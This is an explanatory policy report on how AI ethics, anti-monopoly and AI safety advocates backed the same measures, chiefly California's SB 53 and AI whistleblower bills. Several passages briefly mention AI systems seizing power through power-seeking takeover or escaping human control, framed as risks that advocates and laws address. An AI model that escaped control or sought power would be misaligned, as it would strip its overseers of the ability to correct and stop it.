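# Policy Causes Shared by AI Ethics, Anti-Monopoly and AI Safety Advocates

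## Who are the three groups, and why might they back the same measures?

Several campaigns over artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States have united people who disagree about what is wrong with the technology. Some care most about the discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses that AI systems cause now. Others object to the size and market power of AI companies. A third group fears that much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The three groups have quarrelled in public, at times bitterly, but have ended up supporting the same four measures.

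Whistleblower protections bar companies from punishing employees who report dangers or lawbreaking. Transparency mandates require AI developers to publish or report facts about their models and how they test them, as does California's SB 53, which became law in 2025. The opposition to OpenAI's for-profit conversion aimed to keep the maker of ChatGPT under the control of the nonprofit that founded it. Public compute is computing capacity (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) that a public body funds or owns and offers to researchers, small firms or public agencies.

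### What each group fears, and what it means by power

AI ethics advocates study harms that have already happened and ask who should answer for them. Two of their best-known organisations are the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google, and the AI Now Institute in New York. When they speak of power they mostly mean power over particular people. DAIR (2023) listed the industry's present harms as including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens inequality. It wanted gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing material out of AI systems to have a say in what companies build. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* is about power over the terms of debate. It disputes the story that AI's present course is inevitable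 and any rule is needless friction.

Anti-monopoly advocates start with the company rather than the AI system it sells. The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, both in Washington, campaign for antitrust enforcement across the economy, and Public Citizen, an older consumer group, shares much of their programme. For these groups, power is a dominant firm's ability to dictate terms to customers and suppliers, buy up challengers and spend its profits on political influence. They care about AI largely because a few companies already own the cloud data centres that newer AI firms depend on.

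AI safety advocates fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI, or that somebody will use it to kill on a mass scale. The Future of Life Institute is probably their most visible organisation. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. For a long time, AI safety advocates used "power" to mean the power of the machines. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, still puts takeover by power-seeking AI at the top of its list of problems. But in its *Extreme power concentration*, which first appeared in 2025, Rose Hadshar ranks the danger of people using AI to seize power among the most pressing problems in the world. She argues that some of the dynamics that would let a misaligned system seize power would also help the people who control an obedient one.

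Many organisations fit more than one of these descriptions. The AI Now Institute writes about both corporate dominance and harm to workers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists on the safety side, lists the concentration of expertise, power and capital in a small, unrepresentative group among the harms AI already does. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the best conception of the field draws no sharp line between catastrophic harms and other harms.

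The groups also disagree internally. Safety advocates are split on concentrated power, since a single developer with no rivals would have less reason to skimp on precautions, and fewer people would have access to a model that helps make bioweapons. Hadshar concedes this and leaves open whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks on balance. Anti-monopoly advocates differ over whether to break up a dominant firm or regulate it like a utility. Some ethics advocates consider any bridge to the safety camp a mistake, though Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, judge them a minority.

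### The quarrel over the pause letter

A sharp public fight between ethics and safety advocates began in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

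The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and the paper's authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In a joint reply that DAIR published on 31 March, they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. They also said it exaggerates what the products can do, which helps the companies that sell them, and shifts responsibility from the builders to the software.

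The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which lists discrimination, damage to labour and "the concentration of economic power" as harms worth working on. It also points to the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act and says that present and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges." *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point in reply to the journal *Nature*, whose editors had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

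The two sides were closer on who should decide than on what to fear. DAIR endorsed the letter's proposal for marking synthetic media and agreed with it that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It added only that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make them either.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction with three survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern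 about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe in every condition. The one contrary result came in the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

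*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence, finding that attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But a survey that shows people five headlines in one sitting tests what the public worries about, and DAIR's complaint was at least as much about regulators, funders and university departments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. The survey will therefore do little to reassure ethics advocates who believe that safety organisations have taken the money and the meetings with ministers.

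### Agreement without shared reasons

Two years before the letter, Stix and Maas proposed in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) a way for such people to work together without settling the argument. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the parties agree on a concrete measure without reconciling their reasons for it. Judges do this when they concur in a result on different grounds. Stix and Maas also cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters shared no single philosophy of rights.

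They set two conditions. First, the disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because nobody has time to reason it through. Second, there must be an urgent need to act on some practical matter that the parties share. Both plausibly hold for AI. Neither camp has the evidence to settle whether a machine will one day escape human control, and legislatures are writing laws in the meantime.

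Stix and Maas argue that a common front matters because policymakers treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups and discount each of them. In nanotechnology, they write, a public feud between two leading figures in 2003 turned into a caricature of the whole subject. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals, won over officials and helped make the 1972 treaty possible. Because these examples were chosen with the outcome known, they show that unity can help but not how often it does. The areas Stix and Maas thought ripe for cooperation on AI were norms for publishing risky research, military uses, the integrity of public debate, and protection from opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. Only the last, where they call for transparency and accountability, comes close to one of the four measures.

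Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can be brittle, because the parties have never examined its limits, and a change in the technology may break it without warning. It is also a stopgap. By cutting the argument short, it may commit both sides to policy X when a longer conversation would have led both to prefer policy Y. The worst case, in their view, is an agreement so loose that it settles only on a principle like "responsible development", because the parties have then given up the debate without getting a policy. Stix and Maas also admit that others may dispute their judgment that the matter is urgent. Their argument is further limited because it concerns two camps of scholars. It does not include anti-monopoly advocates as a party, and a scholar who co-signs a paper risks less than an organisation that must answer to donors and members.

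Later writers have tried to say what the common ground contains. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, named six policies that each camp could back for its own reasons:

- more expertise inside government
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking incidents
- disclosure duties for high-stakes AI
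- clear liability for harm

Of the four measures, only disclosure is on the list. Whistleblower law, public compute and OpenAI's conversion are missing, so the alliances on those issues formed without its help. Arnold and Toner also argued that the two camps faced the same opponents. Technology companies and investors were lobbying against both, and a venture capitalist's manifesto had listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy".

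Bristow and colleagues write that AI ethics and AI safety advocates both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both support many of the same proposals. Their deepest difference is over how likely AI is to slip out of control, and most of their disputes about urgency and money follow from it. Bristow and colleagues also report that some ethics advocates set a condition for cooperation, which is that safety advocates acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the fear is sound. The paper withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every attribution.

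Co-authorship data suggest that AI safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords to label each paper and its authors as safety, ethics or mixed. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and concluded that the link is fragile. The 58% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it was still 52.9% after they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. Also, 51% of the authors with two or more papers were labelled mixed. The study shows a real social distance between the fields, but co-authorship is a poor guide to which organisations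 will sign the same letter to a legislature.

### Four measures and twelve reasons

Hadshar, writing from within the safety camp, lists three of the four measures as promising steps against concentrated power: whistleblower protections, transparency and wider sharing of compute. The table gives the most typical reason for each group, but organisations vary, and some hold two or three of these reasons.

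| Measure | AI ethics advocates | Anti-monopoly advocates | AI safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protections | Workers can expose discrimination and abuse without losing their jobs | Insiders can tell enforcers about conduct that rivals and customers cannot see | Staff can warn of a dangerous model, and executives find it harder to conspire |
| Transparency mandates | Outsiders can trace harm to training data and hold the builder to account | Regulators lose less ground to firms that know far more than they do | Governments get early warning of dangerous capabilities |
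| Opposition to OpenAI's conversion | A body that promised to serve the public should stay answerable to it | Investors should not capture charitable assets to build a dominant firm | A board with a safety mission can still overrule the pursuit of profit |
| Public compute | Researchers and public agencies can build and study systems that no company would fund | A public option loosens dependence on a few cloud companies | Independent researchers can test models, and fewer actors control the means to run AI |

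Advocates' reasons for backing a measure affect how they want it drafted. DAIR wants companies to disclose training data and model architectures. A safety advocate who worries about theft or misuse may want an architecture kept secret, and will ask for risk assessments and test results. Both can call their bill a transparency bill, so a reader has to check the clauses to tell them apart. This is a small example of Stix and Maas's worst case.

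Critics of the industry suspect that it will write the federal rules itself. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, responding to an article in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for regulation, warns that such a standard could leave business as it is while displacing state laws (known as preemption). Someone who mainly fears catastrophe might accept that bargain if it secured good safety disclosures, while someone who mainly fears the companies would want to prevent it.

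### What counts as an extreme concentration of power

American antitrust agencies measure ordinary market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with a quarter of a market each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A company can dominate a highly concentrated market and still have to obey a judge. In August 2024, for example, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search.

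Extreme concentration of power is a situation in which a very small group, in a company or a government, holds power that courts, voters, rivals and employees can no longer check. No group has such power over the whole world today. Hadshar points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion, or 0.6% of the world total of $110 trillion. Even this overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys in, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds. She worries that AI could remove a check that is easy to overlook, the need for other people's labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, and each of them can refuse, resign or talk. A leadership that runs on AI workers would need far fewer people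 to go along with it, whether it came to power by force, by wealth or by controlling what others know.

A market with five healthy AI companies would satisfy most antitrust lawyers, but a head of state with exclusive command of military AI could still make himself impossible to remove. Hadshar notes that closer government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. This gives all three groups reason to doubt that moving power from firms to the state is always a gain.

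A measure can have the support of all three groups and still do little about the danger that some of them fear most. Whether the groups made sacrifices to act together and whether the measure limits power are separate questions. Endorsing the same bill is not a sacrifice. A group does make one when it turns down a deal that meets its own demands but drops its partners', spends money defending a clause it does not need, or opposes a company that employs its friends. A measure limits power if a court, a regulator, a rival or an employee can now stop or reverse a decision that a company's leaders could previously make alone. A duty to publish does this only if somebody with the authority to act uses what the company publishes.

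## How did California's SB 53 win support from more than one camp?

Three of the four measures became law in California through SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protects some of their employees from retaliation, and orders a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had included all three measures in SB 1047, an earlier and much tougher bill that Newsom vetoed. Over the following year, Wiener narrowed the bill, expanded part of it and then narrowed it again, while its list of supporters grew.

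### SB 1047 and the veto

The alliance between safety advocates and critics of big companies was in place before SB 53 existed. An earlier bill, SB 1047, had three sponsors, as Californian legislators call outside organisations that help to draft a bill and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the group that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Encode Justice, now Encode AI, is a youth-led nonprofit that began by campaigning against biased algorithms in the courts. Economic Security California Action campaigns on household incomes and corporate power. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed SB 1047, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

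SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to a legislative staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model and make sure they could shut the whole system down before they began training. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have kept the bill's scope up to date. A company whose model killed people or destroyed property would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat. The attorney general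 could also have asked a court for an injunction, so people outside the company would have had a way to stop a release.

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it passed the legislature with broad support. But technology trade groups, OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought it as a threat to innovation, and several of California's members of Congress made the same complaint. According to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), opposition from Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, hurt its chances.

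Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that regulation should rest on evidence about where the technology was heading. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. AI ethics advocates make much the same complaint about laws that sort AI systems by size. Although this objection contributed to the veto, SB 53 kept the size threshold and a definition of harm that begins at mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

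After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on the most advanced AI models. Li had publicly opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. Wiener could then ask Newsom to sign a bill that followed the recommendations of the governor's own experts.

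### Why one bill held three measures

Wiener advanced SB 53 without waiting for the report. The version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 kept only two parts of the old bill, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. He linked them by arguing that innovation needs researchers who have computing power and "the freedom to speak their minds". The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists sixteen supporters, most of them AI safety organisations, and no opponents. The full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May.

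SB 53 gained its disclosure duties in July, three weeks after the working group's report. By then its sponsors had also campaigned against a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress had been considering. Encode AI (2025) says it led five open letters against the ban in six weeks, signed in total by more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The ban failed, and Encode announced the expanded SB 53 in the same press release that celebrated the defeat. Later that month an Assembly committee added annual outside audits from 2030.

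Keeping CalCompute in a bill about catastrophic risk gave Economic Security California Action something to fight for that the safety organisations would probably not have put first. It also made the bill harder to present as an attack on innovation, a charge that had followed SB 1047, because CalCompute would offer computing power to universities and startups. Wiener's office called it "an industrial policy for AI". Including CalCompute also committed the state to little spending. In their 7 August letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, the supporters pointed out that its provisions would take effect only if the legislature appropriated money for them.

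### What each sponsor brought and wanted

SB 53 had a new safety sponsor, the Secure AI Project, in place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Thomas Woodside, the Secure AI Project's co-founder, said the bill's purpose was "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". His most useful public contribution was defending the bill's narrow scope. When critics said it would crush startups, he told Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, that this fear was "overblown", because the law applies only to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

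Encode organised support from people who had never worried about extinction, above all campaigners for children's online safety. On 24 September, more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom in a letter that Encode AI (2025) published. They pointed out that policymakers had failed to regulate social media fifteen years earlier, and that the same companies were now racing to build advanced AI. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* identifies Encode as a main driver of that coalition. The groups' argument is close to an anti-monopoly one because it rests on the record of particular companies rather than on the capabilities of a model. It could persuade a parent or a legislator who found talk of bioweapons far-fetched.

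Economic Security California Action argued for SB 53 as a way to reduce market concentration. In July its director, Teri Olle, described CalCompute as a "public option for cloud computing" that would open up a resource "currently enjoyed by a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies". On the day of signing, its affiliate Economic Security Project complained in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the computing power that advanced AI needs, and hoped that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market".

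The sponsors' reactions to the signing show how little they had to agree on. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called the law's passage "a notable win for California and the AI industry as a whole". He praised the balance between oversight of powerful models and a light burden on startups, and did not mention public compute in the passage that Nolan quotes. Olle, in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), said that AI should benefit everyone, "not just a handful of tech corporations and their investors". She spent half a sentence on the safety standards and most of the rest on CalCompute. Both could claim victory because the bill never required them to say whether the industry had won or lost. Stix and Maas would call this an incompletely theorized agreement, and a fairly solid one, since the parties had settled on actual clauses.

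### Who signed in August

The letter of 7 August, which Encode AI (2025) also published, has 34 signatories, including the three sponsors. The table sorts them by main activity, though some could go in two rows. Encode, for example, works on youth issues, present harms and catastrophic risk.

| Type of group | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | 13 | Secure AI Project, AI Futures Project, Redwood Research, Secure AI Future, Apart Research, AI Policy Tracker, Nonlinear, AI Lab Watch, The Midas Project, ALTER, Existential Risk Observatory, Future of Life Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI |
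| Technology companies and investors | 7 | Elicit, Scorecard, Depict.ai, Eon Systems, Momentum, EarningsStream, Trevi Digital Assets Fund |
| Children's and youth groups | 3 | Encode AI, Common Sense Media, Center for Youth and AI |
| Digital rights, transparency and whistleblower support | 3 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Transparency Coalition, The Signals Network |
| Corporate power and economic justice | 2 | Economic Security California Action, Tech Oversight California |
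| Trade unions | 2 | California Federation of Labor Unions, District Council of Iron Workers |
| Others | 4 | AI for Animals, All Girls Allowed, Frontlines Foundation, Brandes Lab at NYU |

Safety organisations were the largest group of supporters but well short of a majority. Two supporters were anti-monopoly advocates, and about as many were from the groups closest to AI ethics. Counting names overstates the importance of small organisations, because legislators know that AI Lab Watch was largely one researcher's project while the California Federation of Labor Unions represents most of the state's organised workers.

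Support for SB 53 extended beyond the groups that signed the August letter. On 11 September the Assembly committee's staff listed 54 supporters (counting Encode's three entries as one). Those that had not signed the letter included the University of California, the service workers' union SEIU, the housing and labour group TechEquity Action, several parents' organisations and the AI company Anthropic.

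### What the September amendments took out

Wiener's bill changed again on 5 September, a week before the Assembly vote. Committee staff wrote that the new text narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the law's $500 million revenue test. Under SB 1047, a developer at the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs could have owed $10 million for a first offence. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, called the penalties relatively weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act. The reduction was a loss for everyone who wanted strong penalties for breaking the law. Anti-monopoly groups perhaps had the most reason to object, since they regard small fines on rich companies as a cost of doing business.

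The final text of SB 53 dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described a July version that covered them as well as employees, and that also restrained developers from using contracts to silence firms that assess catastrophic risk for them. An outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw now has no protection under SB 53, which is mainly a loss for safety advocates, who rely on such testers. Ethics advocates also had an interest in protecting contractors, who do much of the low-paid work behind AI. But even the July version protected only reports about catastrophic risk or breaches of the bill itself, so it would not have covered a content moderator's complaint about working conditions.

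A new clause preempts city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city can still restrict its police department's use of facial recognition, for example. The practical loss was small, because cities had shown little interest in regulating the training of large models. But the clause was awkward for a coalition that had spent June urging Congress not to override the states.

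The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of the models they use internally. The final version instead has large developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and exempts the summaries from public records law. Safety researchers, journalists and rival companies will not see them. This matters for concentrated power as well as for safety, because a company could gain a decisive advantage from a system it never sells. State officials will have some information, but the public will have to trust them to use it diligently.

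Several other changes drew less attention:

- The requirement for independent audits from 2030 disappeared.
- The full set of duties now applies above $500 million in annual revenue instead of $100 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the legislature.
- The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) became a reportable incident only if somebody is killed or injured as a result.
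- Risks from lawful activity of the federal government no longer count as catastrophic risks.

One change went the other way, as the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk dropped from 100 people to 50.

Safety advocates bore most of these losses. The August letter to the legislature had mentioned the audits and the attorney general's power to update the law's scope, but neither was in the bill a month later. CalCompute was left almost unchanged, so Economic Security California Action kept the provision it wanted.

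No group appears to have withdrawn its support after the bill was amended. The staff list of 11 September still has all 34 of the August signatories, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the new text. Later statements are better evidence. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* names Tech Oversight California, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Center for AI and Digital Policy among the groups that wrote to Newsom in late September, more than two weeks after the amended text became public. In *What They Are Saying*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published after the legislature passed the bill, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media called it "a triumph for transparency and trust".

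This loyalty is weaker evidence of an alliance than it looks, because the cuts were a response to the bill's opponents and no partner had to give up a demand for another's sake. The real test would have been to offer the safety organisations a stronger bill without CalCompute, or Economic Security California Action a funded cluster without the disclosure rules, but nobody made either offer.

### Anthropic's support and the industry's objections

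Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, after what KQED calls "more cautious support" for SB 1047. Its letter describes the bill as amended in September, with confidential summaries of internal assessments. The company preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said the new duties would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. Safety advocates make the same argument, and it is a reasonable one. But a company that already did what the bill required could support it without changing much, so Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence of whether the law constrains anyone today.

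OpenAI and Meta did not endorse the bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step", and OpenAI said it was pleased to see a path toward harmonisation with the federal government. Lima-Strong reports that two trade associations that count some of the companies as members, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, had urged Newsom to veto it. All nine organisations that registered as opposed, or opposed unless amended, represent businesses.

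Opponents disagreed about whether the law covered too few companies or too many. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that it ignored small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a modest firm can build a powerful model. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said that it risked "squeezing out startups" and "entrenching the biggest players". McCune's objection deserves an answer because anti-monopoly advocates share his worry about entrenchment. The revenue threshold mostly addresses it. A startup below that threshold that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it is exempt from the safety framework and the regular risk summaries. Rules that are lighter for startups seem unlikely to entrench Google.

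The associations also argued that a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error, that companies should get 60 days to correct a violation, and that existing law already protected whistleblowers. The Assembly passed the bill anyway, by 45 votes to 7, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), appeals to the industry in its title.

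### Who stayed out

The Assembly committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include the best-known national organisations from the AI ethics camp (DAIR and the AI Now Institute) or the anti-monopoly camp (the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project and Public Citizen). Their absence does not show that they disliked the bill. National groups often leave state bills to local allies, and the list includes only positions registered with the legislature, so it would miss criticism in an essay or interview. Both camps did have representatives in California, with TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy closer to the ethics side and Tech Oversight California closer to the anti-monopoly side.

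An ethics advocate would find few reasons in the text of SB 53 to campaign for it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident that involves an expert-level weapon, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model that escapes control. A hiring system that rejects thousands of qualified applicants because of their race would not meet that definition, however much harm it does. Developers do not have to disclose what data they trained on. Wiener's office advertised that the law creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, so it does not help people who have already been hurt.

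That last concession also mattered outside the ethics camp. Independent audits and clear liability were on Arnold and Toner's 2024 list of policies that ethics and safety advocates could both support. SB 1047 had provided for audits and for penalties when a model caused serious harm, but the final version of SB 53 had neither.

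## What would whistleblower protections for AI workers do, and who secured them?

SB 53 also added a chapter to California's labour code to protect AI workers who warn of danger. Section 1102.5 of the code already barred employers from punishing employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary from a legal think tank, that older section has two gaps that matter for AI. It leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to probe models for dangerous behaviour, and it does not protect workers who report a danger that breaks no law.

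Much of the conduct that worries AI safety advocates is legal. Training a model that could help somebody design a pathogen is not usually an offence, so an employee who reports it may have no violation to point to. Federal law gives such employees little protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the federal government. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that their report has to concern securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. New York is the main exception among the states, because its law also protects private-sector workers who report a danger to the public.

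### Where the demand came from

AI ethics researchers ran into this gap before safety researchers did. Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team in late 2020 when the company told her to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Shortly before she left, she had asked on Twitter whether anybody was working on protections for AI ethics researchers modelled on whistleblower law. A law that protects people who report crimes would have done little to protect her, because the paper accused nobody of a crime.

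The following year California passed the Silenced No More Act. One of its main campaigners was Ifeoma Ozoma, who had broken a nondisclosure agreement to accuse Pinterest, her former employer, of discrimination. The act stops employers from using settlement and severance agreements to keep workers quiet about harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts at work. Because it deals with how a company treats its staff, it does not help a worker who finds that the company's product treats customers unfairly.

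AI safety researchers came to the issue through a dispute over shares. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, but no law required it to.

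In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

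- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never to withhold earned pay as punishment for it
- to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support open criticism, so long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Gebru wanted to publish research and Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public of a catastrophe, but the laws and bills that followed mostly protect people who speak to officials.

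### What the laws and bills cover

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025. Two other Republicans and three Democrats cosponsored it. In June 2026 he and one of the Democrats, Chris Coons, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. The European Union relies on a general whistleblower directive from 2019, which each member state turns into national law. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act.

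The table lists the main terms. The entries for the federal bill come from the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the text as introduced. Those for SB 53 come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law. Those for the amendment are based on Sayidali and colleagues' description.

| | SB 53 | S. 1792 | Defence-bill amendment | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
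| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and others with a working link, plus relatives |
| Which disclosures | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | AI-related breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI | Nearly the same as S. 1792 | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act |
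| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, and colleagues with power to act | Officials and people inside the company | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Remedies | Court orders to halt retaliation, legal fees, and the labour code's existing remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Close to S. 1792 | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
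| Arbitration | No clause | Employers cannot force a worker into arbitration first | Bars forced arbitration clauses | Prior arbitration agreements cannot waive the worker's rights |

Sayidali and colleagues count the cover for contractors as an improvement that the amendment makes on the bill, but the bill already had it.

The two American standards, in SB 53 and S. 1792, have nearly the same wording, but only SB 53 sets a minimum level of harm. It protects a report of "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if the danger results "from a catastrophic risk", which means it must meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal government's own whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

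LawAI thinks California's threshold will deter whistleblowers. An employee can seldom tell in advance whether a new kind of failure would kill 49 people or 51, and deaths spread over many separate incidents might not count at all. New York's law, by contrast, covers serious harm to one person. SB 53 softens the test by requiring only reasonable cause for the belief, so an employee can be wrong about the number, but she still needs grounds for thinking it is that high.

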